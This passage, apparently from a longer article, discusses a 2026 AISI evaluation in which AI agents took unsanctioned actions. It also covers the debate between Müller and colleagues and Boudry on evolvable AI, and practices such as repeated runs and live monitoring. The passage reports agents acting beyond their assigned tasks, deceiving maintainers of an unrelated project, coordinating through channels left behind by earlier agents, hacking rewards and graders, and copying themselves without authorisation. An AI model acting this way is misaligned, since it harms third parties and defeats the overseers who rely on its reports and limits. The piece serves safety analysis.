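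The institute's figures give these rates for each model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates are less informative than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. In Lenski's replays of EQU, by contrast, the populations could not affect one another.

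As in Tierra, a shared environment made the collaboration possible. Shared memory let Ray's programs run their neighbours' code, and the internet let the agents use what others had left behind. OpenAI likewise reports that its models communicated through unauthorised channels. But the agents in AISI's test were not competing to leave copies, so Hamilton's rule doesn't explain why they helped each other. A simpler explanation is that they had the same task. Testing one agent at a time would miss such strategies, just as testing each of the ancestor's mutants alone would have missed the parasite.

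AISI writes that the conduct reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate", and its earlier decisions are consistent with this. It granted open internet access, ran no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live, and gave no instruction against targeting people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, began his comment on the report with "It happened again", which suggests he was less surprised.

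Both reactions make sense because they concern predictions at different levels of detail. OpenAI's disclosure came four days before the unsanctioned activity began, so an informed observer could have predicted that some agent would go outside its assigned task to solve it. It was much harder to predict that an agent would do so by deceiving the maintainers of an unrelated project.

Difficulty contributed to the outcome. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, so honest success again looked hopeless. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. When AISI published its report, it could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. The evidence was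 mixed, and AISI was still analysing it.

### Evolvable AI

None of this required AI systems to reproduce. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked what would happen if they did. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. This distinction closely follows the one between a written fitness function and implicit fitness.

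Müller and colleagues write that in an ecosystem, selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". The digital record supports this under some conditions. Parasites evolved in Barricelli's numbers, Tierra and simulated RNA, all of which let one replicator exploit another's copying. But no parasite lineage lasted in the RNA simulations at the highest mutation rate, and no replicators arose in SUBLEQ.

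Müller and colleagues do not consider breeding safe either. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that farmers selected animals for traits that left human control intact, such as the taste of the milk, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could weaken control. They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistance. Ofria's filter had this effect on his organisms. Selection for escape need not always be the strongest, though, because the advantage of escaping a filter depends on what the filter removes.

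The main dispute is over how closely current AI resembles an ecosystem. One of the paper's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that evolves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on coding benchmarks. These changes can improve an agent's ability to write code, which affects how well the system produces later versions. Müller and colleagues think such methods make AI more like an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, and that these largely determine which agents have offspring.

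Boudry makes the stronger argument here, but his classification is less reassuring than he suggests. People also chose the scores in Sims's and Krčah's experiments, and exploits still emerged. A forecaster who accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder should expect it to exploit its benchmarks rather than produce parasites.

Boudry had made the underlying argument a year earlier with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*. They compare today's AI systems to domesticated animals, which people select for obedience and helpfulness, and see grave danger only if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Boudry's example is chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make moves, while AISI's agents could contact strangers. And in Miikkulainen's class, the evolved player could also only make moves,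 yet it won by crashing its opponents.

Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls selection centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and later users may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, and that dog owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. If so, harm from an AI bred to deceive would come from the breeder's intentions. Hacker-Opus is a counterexample to this as a general rule, since nobody wanted it to attack third parties, but its training rewarded behavior similar enough to lead to such attacks.

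In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry stresses that a deployed model gains no reproductive advantage by deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on deception. The Hacker-Opus results are consistent with his view on self-preservation, since they contain no sign of it. They also show that a system pursuing a score can do serious damage without any interest in its own survival.

If AI systems went feral, Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner, and points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In software, parasites have repeatedly exterminated their hosts, for example in the RNA simulations when the strings mixed freely. Boudry also associates the danger with thousands or millions of generations of selection. In Tierra, a full memory of organisms needed only about 300,000 steps to copy themselves once each, so the first parasites typically appeared after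 about ten generations. These parasites had no drive for dominance, but once a program copies itself efficiently, the number of generations required offers little protection against others that exploit it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They accept that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. Evolution requires variation as well as copying, and variation is already plentiful because every new model adds to it, as Rob Brooks notes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. The copies must also inherit their differences, and those differences must affect how many further copies they leave.

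Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking systems for these ingredients. An assessor would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, what makes them vary, what selects among them, and what parts of the outside world the system can reach. By these criteria, AISI's agents had extensive access and left materials that later agents used, but AISI's account describes no self-copying. Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records and forbid agents from deploying themselves unsupervised. The Avida work supports keeping lineage records, because Lenski's team needed complete lineages to discover that a harmful mutation had made EQU possible.

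Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against irreversible harm. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out what people lose by forgoing a technology, and cites deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree mainly about urgency and about how tightly to regulate systems that people still breed.

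### Practices that carry over

Repeated runs are as useful for AI as for Avida, but finding rare failures takes a great many. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 independent runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in 122 runs. Testers would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, while a million uses of the finished system would produce about 100 cases. Müller and colleagues have this problem in mind when they call the evaluation of complex AI "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators judge behaviour without understanding what causes it. Boudry responds that dog breeders have always worked this way, but a developer's mistake is present in every copy of the model rather than in a single dog.

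Language models leave long written transcripts, so it is easier to check what they did, as well as how they scored, than it is with evolved creatures. After four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic searched its records for others (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Digital-evolution researchers could not have watched that many creatures by eye, but such a search finds only what the reviewing model recognises.

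Inspectors also have to test a system under the conditions that bring out the behaviour. Hacker-Opus passed ordinary audits because they lacked a grader to satisfy, and Avida's organisms copied themselves differently inside and outside Ofria's test. One answer is to make tests resemble normal use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real deployment. They list the range of scenarios and the models' awareness of evaluation among the method's limitations.

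Developers can also look for exploits before training rewards them. Sims found faults in his simulator by letting creatures exploit them, and a developer can similarly have a capable model attack a grader before using that grader in training. Qi and colleagues recommend such attacks, along with monitoring training transcripts and using inoculation prompts for the hacking that still occurs. They expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve. Impossible tasks are easy to add and useful because any success on one reveals a gap in the grader.

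Fixes need their own tests, as Krčah discovered when his second scoring rule rewarded even taller creatures than the first. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* recommends checking each fix on randomised scenarios that were not used in training. Random test inputs slowed Ofria's organisms but did not solve his problem. The same article acknowledges that its method does not deal with a model that deliberately works against the tests.

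A repair can also look successful because the testers measured the wrong thing. *Shallow Beliefs* describes an attempt to replace inoculation prompts with training on artificial documents, written to instil the belief that hacking is compatible with good conduct. After the training, the model affirmed that belief much more often, even under hostile questioning, but the paper's subtitle reports that the training did not prevent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its subtitle that common interventions can hide misalignment behind "contextual triggers". Developers should therefore repeat the original test and also vary its setting.

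Some precautions work even if nobody has predicted the strategy a system will use. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents of 2026 involved different technical failures, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents. AISI is now introducing live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and will check that each task can be solved in the intended way. In July its agents had faced few such barriers. A human maintainer stopped the most serious attempt by refusing the code, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.
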